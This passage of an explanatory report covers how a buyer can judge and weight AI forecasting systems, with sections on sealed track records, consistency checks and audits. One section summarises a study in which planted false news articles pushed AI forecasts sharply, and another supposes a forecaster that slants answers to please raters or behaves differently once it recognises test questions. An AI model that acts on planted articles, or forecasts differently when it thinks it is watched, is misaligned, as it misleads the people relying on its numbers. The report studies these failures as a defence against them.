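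The Good Judgment Project's best method pushed its combined probabilities towards 0 or 100%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that when forecasters have different information, a small push is more likely to help than to hurt. But for rare events, the push can be in the wrong direction. Multiplying the average log-odds by 1.5 would lower the manager's 18% to 9%, although both forecasters had found reasons to think a closure was more likely than usual. For a rare event, she should push the combined probability away from the past frequency instead of away from 50%.

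To choose between these rules, she needs at least a list of the articles and data behind the opaque forecast.

### What should change the weight?

A longer record should move the weight away from wherever she started. Suppose she starts at 50%, then compares her own past estimates with the AI forecasts on *n* live questions that both answered. A weight of 80% on the AI would have given the best scores. Some of that may be luck, so she could treat her starting weight as if it came from 100 earlier questions:

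weight = (100 × 50% + *n* × 80%) ÷ (100 + *n*).

The weight is 56% after 25 questions, 60% after 50, and 74% after 400. The figure of 100 is a judgment, and a more sceptical manager would use a larger number.

A record on a different kind of question should count for less. If the 300 past questions were about shipping crises, the formula gives 72.5% and she rents the storage. If they were about elections and she thinks each is only a tenth as informative, they count as 30 questions, the weight is 57%, and she doesn't rent. But if the new kind of question is just as new to her, her own estimate also deserves less weight, and both estimates should move towards the past frequency.

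When a forecaster has a stake in the outcome, the decision maker should correct the forecast itself, because lowering its weight would leave the bias in the number. Suppose the 30% comes from the company that rents out the storage, and closures have followed only 20% of its past 30% forecasts. She should replace the 30% with 20% before averaging. Equal weights then give a combined chance of 14%, and no weight below 100% on the corrected forecast would justify renting.

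An adviser who knows how much weight a manager gives his forecast can also exploit it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) analyse an adviser who wants to steer a client towards a target in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. Suppose the manager expects a closure to last 10 days and always takes the average of her estimate and the adviser's. If he wants her to plan for 20 days, he should tell her 30. If he knows that she will also consult an AI system that gives 10 days, and will weight all three estimates equally, he should tell her 40. An adviser who honestly believes the closure will last 20 days has the same incentive to exaggerate, so the manager would do better to ask for his estimate before revealing hers, and to score its accuracy later.

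### When two forecasts count as one

Suppose a second AI forecaster also gives 30%. If the manager weights the three estimates equally, the combined chance rises to 21.5%, and she rents. Whether equal weighting is right depends on how often the two AI systems make the same mistakes.

The design effect measures how much a record's effective size shrinks when its questions share a cause, and it also applies to sources. Two equally good sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth 2/1.8, or 1.11, independent ones. Even a hundred such sources would be worth less than 1.25. Counting the two AI forecasts as 1.11 sources gives a combined chance of 18.4%, so she doesn't rent.

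*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of that correlation comes from the way Spiro measures errors, so his conclusion that the three act as "a single oracle with noise" is too strong. Suppose two people each pick a random probability between 25% and 75% for a series of toss-ups. Their picks are unrelated, but both are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.92. Spiro's study was also a backtest of older models.

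Estimates of quantities avoid the problem of yes-or-no outcomes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.69 after adjusting for the size of the true answer. Averaging all 15 models hardly reduced the bias, though it would have cut it almost fourfold if their biases had been independent.

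Buying forecasts from different companies may somewhat reduce the errors they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, were more likely to choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests. When two closely related models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. But more accurate models also shared more errors, so two leading systems may make similar mistakes even if they come from different companies. A study of small models found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

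A shared market price can have the same effect as a shared model. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of ForecastBench forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, though some of them may not have copied it.

A less accurate source can be the better one to add if its errors are less correlated with those of the source a decision maker already has. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes this point about combining models. Suppose her present source has an average squared error of 1. Averaging it with an equally accurate source lowers this to 0.95 if the two sources' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Adding a source with twice the squared error but uncorrelated errors lowers it to 0.67 if she gives the new source a third of the weight.

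The same reasoning applies to the manager's own errors. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone who doesn't know how good an AI system is can still be sure of gaining from it. In their basic model, she can if

shared error < minimum AI information × share of noise in her estimates.

Shared error is the covariance between the decision maker's errors and the AI system's, and AI information is the covariance between the system's forecasts and the truth. If the minimum AI information is 0.4, the shared error must be below 0.2 when half the variation in her estimates is noise, and below 0.04 when she is an expert and only a tenth is noise. An expert who doesn't know the system's quality therefore needs one that makes different mistakes from hers. If she knew its quality exactly, any new information in its forecasts would help, which is another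 reason to want a good record.

Byun and Wilder also tried to make a language model's mistakes less like people's by changing its instructions. On forecasts of 43 social-science experiments, telling the model to reason as a contrarian changed the correlation between its errors and people's from 0.22 to −0.34. Combining its forecasts with people's then reduced the error by about 6%. The contrarian instruction was the only one of 12 attempts that made the correlation negative.

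Combining forecasts can also make them worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest to predict which new ventures would succeed, in which averaging the forecasts of the best human and the best model did worse than using that model alone. But the researchers knew which model was best only after seeing the results. An investor choosing beforehand might still have preferred an average.

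### How people weigh advice

People rarely calculate weights, and experiments show two opposite tendencies.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with between 206 and 1,036 participants each. The task was either to predict how well business students had done or to rank American states by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw the results of 10 or 15 forecasts by a statistical model, by a person or by both. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's.

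The model was clearly the better choice, since people's average errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's on the students and 90 to 97% larger on the states. Yet in all four experiments that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model forecast more accurately. Even those 610 chose it less often than people who had never seen its results, though in one experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

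In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore tested people who hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, were given 163 pounds as advice, and guessed again. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. In another experiment, with 403 participants, 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another person's, and 66% chose it over their own.

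The two sets of results are compatible, because people are fairly willing to use an algorithm until they see it fail, and then they react too strongly. The manager could guard against this by deciding beforehand how many bad forecasts would make her lower the weight she gives them. Letting her staff adjust the forecasts might also help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people use imperfect algorithms more if they can modify them even slightly.

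Even people who like algorithms may give them too little weight. In an experiment with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues told some that an algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates. Those participants moved only 34% of the way towards the advice, although moving all the way would have been more accurate. In a further experiment, 70 American national security professionals largely ignored advice from any source, and they forecast less accurately than 301 members of the public when the advice came from an algorithm. That comparison used only three forecasting questions, so it is weak evidence about professionals in general.

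### Forecasting with a language model's help

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people an AI assistant and asked them six questions about the following weeks, such as how many refugees would reach Europe by sea. One group's assistant followed the advice given to superforecasters. A second group's assistant had instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

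Both stronger assistants reduced people's errors, by 24% and 28%, and the biased one did no worse than the good one. This is odd because the biased assistant's own forecast on the refugee question was almost six times the true number, while the good assistant's was about 20% too high. Participants may have ignored absurd answers and used the assistants in other ways, but the experiment can't show whether they did. When one unusual question about Bitcoin is excluded, the reductions were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the biased one. Six questions are too few to settle which assistant was better, however many people answer them. The experiment dates from November 2023, when AI forecasters were much weaker.

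*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a pilot using live Polymarket questions. The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better).

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
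| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

People who used AI to confirm a guess did worse than someone who always says 50%. Ming grouped people by how they worked after watching them, so their working styles may not have caused the differences between groups, and two groups had only nine members. Still, copying the market price would have beaten every group's average.

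Combining people and AI in a market may work better than relying on either alone. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes markets on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Mixed markets were at least as accurate overall as those with only people or only AI traders, though results varied by field.

Liu and Sinchaisri measured how much weight people give to AI recommendations in a game in which 69 participants forecast figures for a city. When participants saw two AI recommendations, they gave roughly a third of the weight in their final forecasts to their own first estimate and the rest to the AI recommendations. These weights are reasonable if all three estimates are equally good and independent, but they give the AI too much weight if both recommendations come from the same model.

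### Do explanations help, or only persuade?

Experiments so far give clearer evidence that explanations can increase reliance on a forecast than that they help someone like the manager decide when to override it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) analysed 6,255 judgments and found that people followed AI predictions more often when a neutral explanation came with them. Explanations written to be very persuasive had less effect, perhaps because they sounded unconvincing.

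*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no statistical evidence that explanations improved accuracy beyond the benefit of seeing the AI answer. When that answer was wrong, people who saw a language model's explanation got the right answer 16% of the time, compared with 38% for those who saw the AI system's probability instead, though the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The tasks were reasoning puzzles, so the numbers may not apply to forecasts of world events.

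Looking at the evidence may make people more careful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI explanations tended to rely on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on it less. These are correlations, and sceptical people may be more likely to check the evidence. Even so, the manager should spend her time on the articles behind the forecast, because a model's explanation may not reflect its method.

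### One decision or many

The 20% threshold works well for a company that makes many small decisions like this one. Some rentals will be unnecessary and the company will be unprepared for some closures, but the gains and losses roughly balance over the years. The manager can also record both forecasts each time and correct the weight as results come in.

If a decision can wait, the weight matters less. Suppose the owner will hold the storage for a week for $3,000, and peace talks will end within that week. The manager gives the talks a 30% chance of failing. She thinks the chance of closure will be 50% if they fail and about 4% if they succeed, which fits her combined estimate of 18%. If she rents only after a failure, her average gain is 0.3 × ($50,000 − $20,000) − $3,000 = $6,000. Renting today would lose $2,100 on average, so waiting is better, provided the strait doesn't close during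 the week.

The threshold should be lower when a single loss could bankrupt the company, because no later gains could make up for it. If the directors decide that losing $100,000 would do as much harm as $200,000 of ordinary losses, the threshold falls to 10%. The manager's own estimate is already at least that high, so she should rent unless the other evidence points to a lower chance. But if the protective action is irreversible, such as selling the ships, she should demand more evidence before acting.

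A decision maker facing a one-off decision will never collect enough results to check how much weight she should give an opaque forecast. She can still calculate the break-even weight, at which her best choice changes, and ask whether she could defend it to a colleague who distrusts the source. If selling her fleet is the better choice only when she gives 90% of the weight to a system that has never forecast a blockade, she probably couldn't defend that weight.

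### Who answers for a failure?

Buying a forecast doesn't transfer responsibility for using it. The American banking guidance of 2011 required banks to validate their own use of purchased models for this reason. A sensible contract would make the seller responsible for providing an honest record, announcing changes to the model and disclosing any stake in the outcome. The manager is still responsible for how much weight she gave the forecast, and the directors are responsible for how large a loss they chose to risk.

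Fear of blame can distort how much weight a decision maker gives a forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues cite 2013 research by Shaffer and others, which found that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. A manager who expects this may follow the diplomat even if the AI system has the better record, or use the system and keep quiet about it. The manager may be just as tempted to blame the system for a failure, particularly when nobody can examine its method.

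Both are harder if she writes down her own estimate before seeing the AI forecast, then records the forecast, the weight she gave it, the threshold and her reasons before the outcome is known. If she decides against renting at 18% and the strait closes, as it will in nearly one such case in five, the directors can use this record to check whether the weight was reasonable given what she knew, instead of judging her by the closure alone.

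## What should an AI forecasting system have to show before it is relied on?

The shipping manager judges an AI forecasting system mostly by a track record supplied by the company selling it. She needs to know that the record is complete and was produced by the system she is buying. She also needs to know how the system behaves in conditions the record doesn't cover, such as when someone publishes false news about the strait.

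### Sealing forecasts in advance

A company may not want to publish a forecast before the event, because customers pay for it and traders could copy it. It can still use a cryptographic hash to prove later that it made the forecast in time. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to make two files with the same hash.

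1. The company writes its forecasts in a file and adds a long random string.
2. It computes the file's hash and lodges it with an outsider that records the date, such as a public archive or a blockchain.
3. After the events, it publishes the file.
4. Anyone can compute the hash again. If it matches the one lodged earlier, the file hasn't changed since that date.

The random string stops rivals from working out the forecast from its hash. The contest that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed records probabilities to a hundredth of a percentage point, so there are only 10,001 possible forecasts for each question. Without the random string, a rival could hash them all in moments and see which one matched.

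The date of a forecast has to come from an outsider. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper about a model that turns questions into database queries, used a hashed plan for each experiment, but the dates come from the researchers' own records. One plan first appears in those records together with its results. The researchers intend to use an outside registry in future.

Sealing forecasts alone doesn't stop a company from hiding its failures. It could seal 1,024 files, one for every possible set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and later open only the one with every answer right. To prevent this, the company must also commit to the full list of questions, with a single forecast for each.

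In *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025) do something like this for an underwater volcano off Oregon. They add new hashes to a public list about once a month and promise to publish every forecast, right or wrong, after the next eruption, so a missing file would be obvious. But they plan to decide what counts as a successful forecast only after publishing the forecasts, so they could unintentionally choose a lenient standard.

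*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) also fixes the scoring rule in advance. Gracia's program, whose method is secret, lists twenty medical research topics that it predicts will grow quickly. A topic succeeds if the number of papers on it triples within three years and reaches at least 100 a year. For the two latest lists, Gracia also sealed the full set of candidates the program chose from.

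The choice of candidates determines the baseline. In a backtest with 120 places to fill, the program picked 85 successes. Random picks would have given 1.8 successes if drawn from all topics and 26.7 if drawn from the program's own candidates. The program looks either 47 or 3 times better than chance, depending on the baseline, and a company that chose its baseline after the backtest would be tempted to use the first figure. Gracia developed the program knowing the outcomes, so live evidence will come only when the sealed lists reach their scoring dates in 2029 and 2030.

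Sealing a list of forecasts costs almost nothing, but as Gracia points out, it proves that the list existed on a certain date, not that it is right. Sealing also can't show whether a person quietly corrected the AI system's forecasts before the company sealed them.

### Which version earned the record?

A forecasting system's track record applies to one combination of language model, scaffold and data sources, and it's hard to tell from a list of changes which ones affect accuracy. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots with the same model but different search setups, and any differences in their scores could have been luck. But after surveying 39 bot developers about an earlier tournament, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding choices matter much more once everyone uses a leading model.

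New data can also change the output of an unchanged program. When Gracia reran the frozen program on an updated database, one list contained the same twenty topics, but eight of them were in different positions.

Public track records often mix results from different versions of a system. Metaculus lets developers improve their bots during a tournament, so one score can cover several versions. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the changes to Cassi between January and July 2026 only in general terms.

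A company can estimate how much of the old record a new version deserves by running both on the same questions. The first comparison needs no outcomes. If the old forecast is *e* away from the true probability and the new one differs from the old by *d*, the new version's expected Brier score is worse by at most

(*e* + *d*)² − *e*² = 2*ed* + *d*².

Suppose the old version's forecasts are off by 10 percentage points. If the new version's forecasts differ from them by 2 points, its expected score is at most 0.0044 worse, and it could reasonably be credited with nearly all of the old version's record. If they differ by 15 points, its expected score could be worse by as much as 0.05, which would erase most good forecasters' lead, so the new version would need results of its own.

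Similar versions are also easier to compare once outcomes arrive. If two versions' forecasts differ by 5 percentage points on events that are about as likely as not, around 200 shared questions are enough to detect a worsening of 0.01 with 80% power. Detecting the same change between forecasters who differ by 15 points would take about 1,760. FutureSearch's backtest cost about a dollar per question, so running both versions on 200 questions might cost $400. The questions should include some about shipping crises, because two versions can agree on almost everything else and differ on those.

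The overlap requires the old version to stay available, but if the company rents its language model, the developer may withdraw it. Developers can also change a rented model without notice. The forecasting company could detect this by saving a few dozen questions with their articles and rerunning them every week. If the forecasts shifted by more than they usually vary between runs, that would mean something had changed.

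Cryptography can also tie a company to one version of its system. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurer whose model has passed an audit. The insurer publishes a commitment, which works like the sealed forecast file, to that exact model. It can then prove to customers that their answers came from the audited model without revealing the model. A forecasting company could do this with its own code, but not with a rented model whose files it has never seen.

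### Live questions set by someone else

The easiest way to stop a company from choosing easy questions or dropping its failures is to have someone else run the test. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that the benchmark releases its 500 questions at midnight and gives entrants 24 hours to answer. It publishes each set of forecasts a day later, so nobody needs to publish a hash of them. According to Dominus, entrants must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and missing answers count as forecasts of 50%.

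A developer can still enter many systems and advertise the luckiest. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) allows each user only one bot that can win prizes, and forbids human help. The *Anonymity Policy* of CAGI, an older genomics contest, let research groups enter anonymously in 2012 but linked each group's anonymous entries, so readers could see whether a method that did fairly well on one challenge had done badly on another.

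The organiser should test each system with and without access to market prices, because some models mostly copy them. Suppose the market's Brier score is 0.080, and the system scores 0.075 with the price and 0.140 without it. If there is a market on the manager's question, the system is slightly more accurate than the price she could look up. If there isn't, she should expect a score closer to 0.140 and compare that with the score from always forecasting the past frequency.

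Hiding the price from a system with web access takes some work, because news articles quote betting odds. Public leaderboards also give customers little help in checking whether it was hidden. Dominus notes that outside entrants don't publish whether their systems saw the price, and that the institute plans to retire the leaderboard for models run without the price.

Live scoring is slow, and few of the questions will be about blockades. The manager could write some questions of her own and ask the organiser to mix them in.

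### Checks that need no outcomes

The manager can test whether a system's probabilities are consistent with each other on the day she buys it. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that the strait will close this month and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that it will stay open. If the system had to bet at those odds, a gambler could sell it two tickets, one for 60 cents that pays $1 if the strait closes and one for 50 cents that pays $1 if it stays open. The system would spend $1.10 and get back $1, losing 10 cents whether or not the strait closed.

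Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the largest profit a gambler can guarantee, under a slightly different betting rule. The gambler replaces each forecast with a new one and earns the natural logarithm of new ÷ old, using the probabilities for whatever happens. Here the best replacements are about 55% for closing and 45% for staying open. If the strait closes, the gambler earns

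ln(0.55 ÷ 0.6) + ln(0.55 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.01,

and the profit is the same if it stays open. For any forecasts *a* for an event and *b* for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

If forecasts for an event and its opposite don't add up to 100%, a gambler can profit by betting against them. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 50% and 51% give 0.0001, so small variations between runs don't count as failures. Forecasts of 89% and 1% give 0.057. They miss 100% by ten points, as forecasts of 50% and 60% do, but an 89% forecast implies an 11% chance of the opposite, and the difference between 1% and 11% matters much more to a gambler than the difference between 50% and 60%.

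The researchers applied ten checks to language models from 2024 and compared the results with the models' Brier scores. In the table, a positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | What it requires | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
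| Both events | Chance of both must be possible given the separate chances | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Opposite | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because better models tend to be better at everything. Even the models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional check correlated much more strongly than the exam did on both sets of questions. It also suits the manager, who needs to know how the chance of closure would change if peace talks failed.

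Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in 15 newer models that forecast stock returns. The models' rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Consistency scores reliably distinguished the two models in 101 of the 105 pairs, compared with 32 for Brier scores.

If a system wrongly treats the closure as certain but answers every related question accordingly, a gambler cannot combine bets at its odds to guarantee a profit. A system that answers 50% to every question passes the opposite and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional one, because its answer for two events both happening should be 50% × 50%, or 25%.

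Companies could also train a system to pass the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy some of them, it did better on those, but neither its results on the others nor its accuracy reliably improved. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on forecasting outcomes also made it more consistent. Consistency may therefore be more a by-product of good forecasting than a cause of it. The manager should write her own checks and keep them from the seller. A few dozen would take an afternoon and cost little, and they are most useful for rejecting a bad system quickly.

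### Can a false article move the forecast?

A source log contains every page the system read, saved as it looked at the time, and the searches that found it. FutureSearch already saves pages for its backtests, and a log of one live forecast could be much smaller. The log would let the manager see whether the 60% depends on a single report, or whether two systems read the same articles. She would still have to remove pages and rerun the forecast to learn how much each page mattered.

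Anyone can publish a web page, including someone who has bet on the outcome. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested how far false news could move AI forecasts on 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench. Their three forecasters searched an archive of 17.4 million news articles, to which the researchers had added invented articles supporting a particular answer. As a control, the researchers also tested the effect of adding balanced articles on the same topics.

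When one forecaster was given a single false article supporting the outcome it had rated less likely, 56% of its forecasts crossed 50%, compared with 12% when it was simply run again. Five false articles raised its forecasts by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 points for five balanced ones. In one case, false reports raised the forecast that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. Labelling the articles as the work of a major news agency or an obscure website made almost no difference.

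A good record under ordinary conditions did not protect the system from false articles. A version that kept only the most relevant articles had a better Brier score on genuine news, but false articles moved its forecasts further. Lu and Zhang tried three defences, and each helped in some conditions, but none was enough alone. They recommend requiring confirmation from independent sources, widening the uncertainty when sources disagree, and comparing forecasts with a market or a human crowd.

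The leading systems may well be harder to fool than the small models used in the experiment, but this should be tested rather than assumed. Even on genuine news, the small models forecast worse than someone who gave every event a 15% chance, which was how often the events actually happened. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) studies a similar threat to AI systems that search the open web.

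The seller can run such a test on a private copy of the system's sources, so no false news reaches the public. The seller should add a slanted article in some runs and a balanced one in others, then compare the forecasts. Some movement is reasonable, since real news often starts with one report, but an unconfirmed story from an unknown website shouldn't move a forecast from 15% to 95%. The test needs only a few dozen runs per question, though it can't rule out manipulation nobody thought to try.

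### Does the forecast change when a decision depends on it?

Human analysts sometimes exaggerate a danger to avoid blame, or play it down to please a superior. An AI system could pick up similar habits in training, for example if people gave higher ratings to cautious answers. It might also recognise benchmark questions by their wording, in which case its forecasts for customers could differ from the ones in its test record.

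The manager can ask the system about the strait twice, giving it the same evidence each time. She asks once as part of a long quiz, and once after explaining that she will reroute her tankers if the answer is above 20%. Her decision doesn't affect the chance of closure, so the two forecasts should be the same. She also needs a control version that replaces the decision with an irrelevant detail, because Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details alone can make forecasts less consistent.

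If the forecast changes only when the decision does, an evaluator has found a problem but not its cause. If the forecast doesn't change at all, the system may still have recognised both versions of the question as tests. An independent scorer could reduce this risk by scoring a random sample of the forecasts that customers requested for real decisions. This would cost little, but customers would have to let the scorer see their questions.

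### Inspection and error reports

Some problems, such as staff editing the forecasts by hand or a company having bet on the outcome, can't be detected from the forecasts alone. Experts who read the code and logs confidentially, as Florida's reviewers do with hurricane models, have a good chance of finding these problems. They can also compute the system's hash to confirm that they examined the same version that produced the track record, but they can't explain why a neural network gives 60% rather than 40%.

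Inspection is probably the most expensive check, since it may take several specialists weeks. It also requires the company to trust them with its secrets. Metaculus' bot rules include a lighter form, in which developers must be willing to share their code or a description of how the bot works, and to let a member of staff inspect the code. Someone other than the seller should choose and pay the inspectors, to avoid the conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies have.

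Public error reports are easier to produce. They should list the false articles that the system treated as true, the forecasts the company withdrew and any mistakes in scoring. Gracia keeps a public register of corrections, which includes an earlier count of 88 successes that turned out to cover only 80 distinct topics. Such openness is rare. In a survey of public sources in September 2026, Gracia found no commercial provider or public programme that had published an evaluation of its own past lists of emerging topics.

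A company that publishes its errors can look worse than a rival that hides them. Customers can correct for this by requiring the same error report from every bidder, but those reports won't include errors that the bidders haven't noticed.

### What do companies disclose now?

AI forecasting companies mostly disclose scores and a rough outline of their methods, while the benchmarks disclose the forecasts themselves.

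| Organisation | What it discloses | What it withholds or leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | The main steps of its scaffold | Exact changes between versions |
| Torchcast | That it combines several AI agents, using its own models and commercial ones | The design, which is proprietary |
| FutureSearch | Scores of its basic agents and how it saves web pages | Its best methods |
| ForecastBench | Every set of forecasts, a day after the deadline | Entrants' code, and the names of anonymous teams |
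| Metaculus | The reasoning that bots post with each forecast | Code that only its staff may inspect |

The institute's July announcement describes Cassi's and Torchcast's systems but gives no results from consistency checks or tests with false articles, so a customer would have to ask for them.

FutureSearch publishes a live result. In August 2025 its system forecast the revenue, profit margins and payouts of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An imaginary portfolio based on those forecasts had returned 26.6% by May 2026, compared with 16.9% for the index. But nine months of share prices only indirectly test forecasts that run to 2030 and beyond. The portfolio also bet against overvalued companies, so the index isn't a like-for-like baseline.

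FutureSearch warns customers not to trust its accuracy based on benchmarks, and tells them to read the forecasts and decide for themselves. The warning is fair, but it is hard to judge a forecast by reading it, because a bad forecast can come with a persuasive report.

### Which checks suit which decision?

The scheme in this table is a synthesis of the checks above, not an existing standard.

| | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
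|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Renting storage for $20,000 | Rerouting tankers for $2 million | Selling the fleet |
| Advance record | Customer saves every forecast | Outside timestamp and full list of questions | The same, with an independent body keeping the list |
| Live score | Result on a public benchmark | Several hundred questions set by others, with and without prices | The same, plus questions close to the one at hand |
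| New versions | Seller announces changes | Old and new versions overlap | No change without fresh approval |
| Consistency | A few reworded questions | Opposite and conditional checks | Checks on every forecast behind the decision |
| Sources | List of links | Saved pages and false-article tests | Outside testers, and people who confirm the key facts |
| Inspection and errors | Seller tells customers about errors | Public error reports | Public error reports and confidential expert inspection |

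The tiers are based on the cost of each check. If either forecast was exactly right, the storage rental would gain or lose the company about $10,000 on average, so the manager can't justify a $50,000 inspection for that decision alone. If 500 customers shared the bill, each would pay $100. The expensive checks therefore make more sense for an industry association or a regulator than for a single buyer.

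The response to a failure should also depend on which test the system fails. If a company has dropped bad forecasts from its record, the manager should ignore that record because it is no longer reliable. If a false article changes a system's forecasts too easily, she could still use the system as long as someone confirms the main reports first. If a new version differs sharply from the old one, she can give it a low weight at first and raise the weight as good results come in.

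A system could pass every check and still have no track record of forecasting for decisions like selling the fleet. For a decision like that, the manager should want a good case for selling that doesn't depend on the forecast.

If she has to decide about her tankers by Friday, she has no time for a new live test. But she can ask the seller for the sealed record and the version number, spend an afternoon on consistency checks, and have the seller rerun the forecast without the market price or the article that most influenced the forecast. If the seller refuses, she can choose the tankers' route using her own estimate and the market price.
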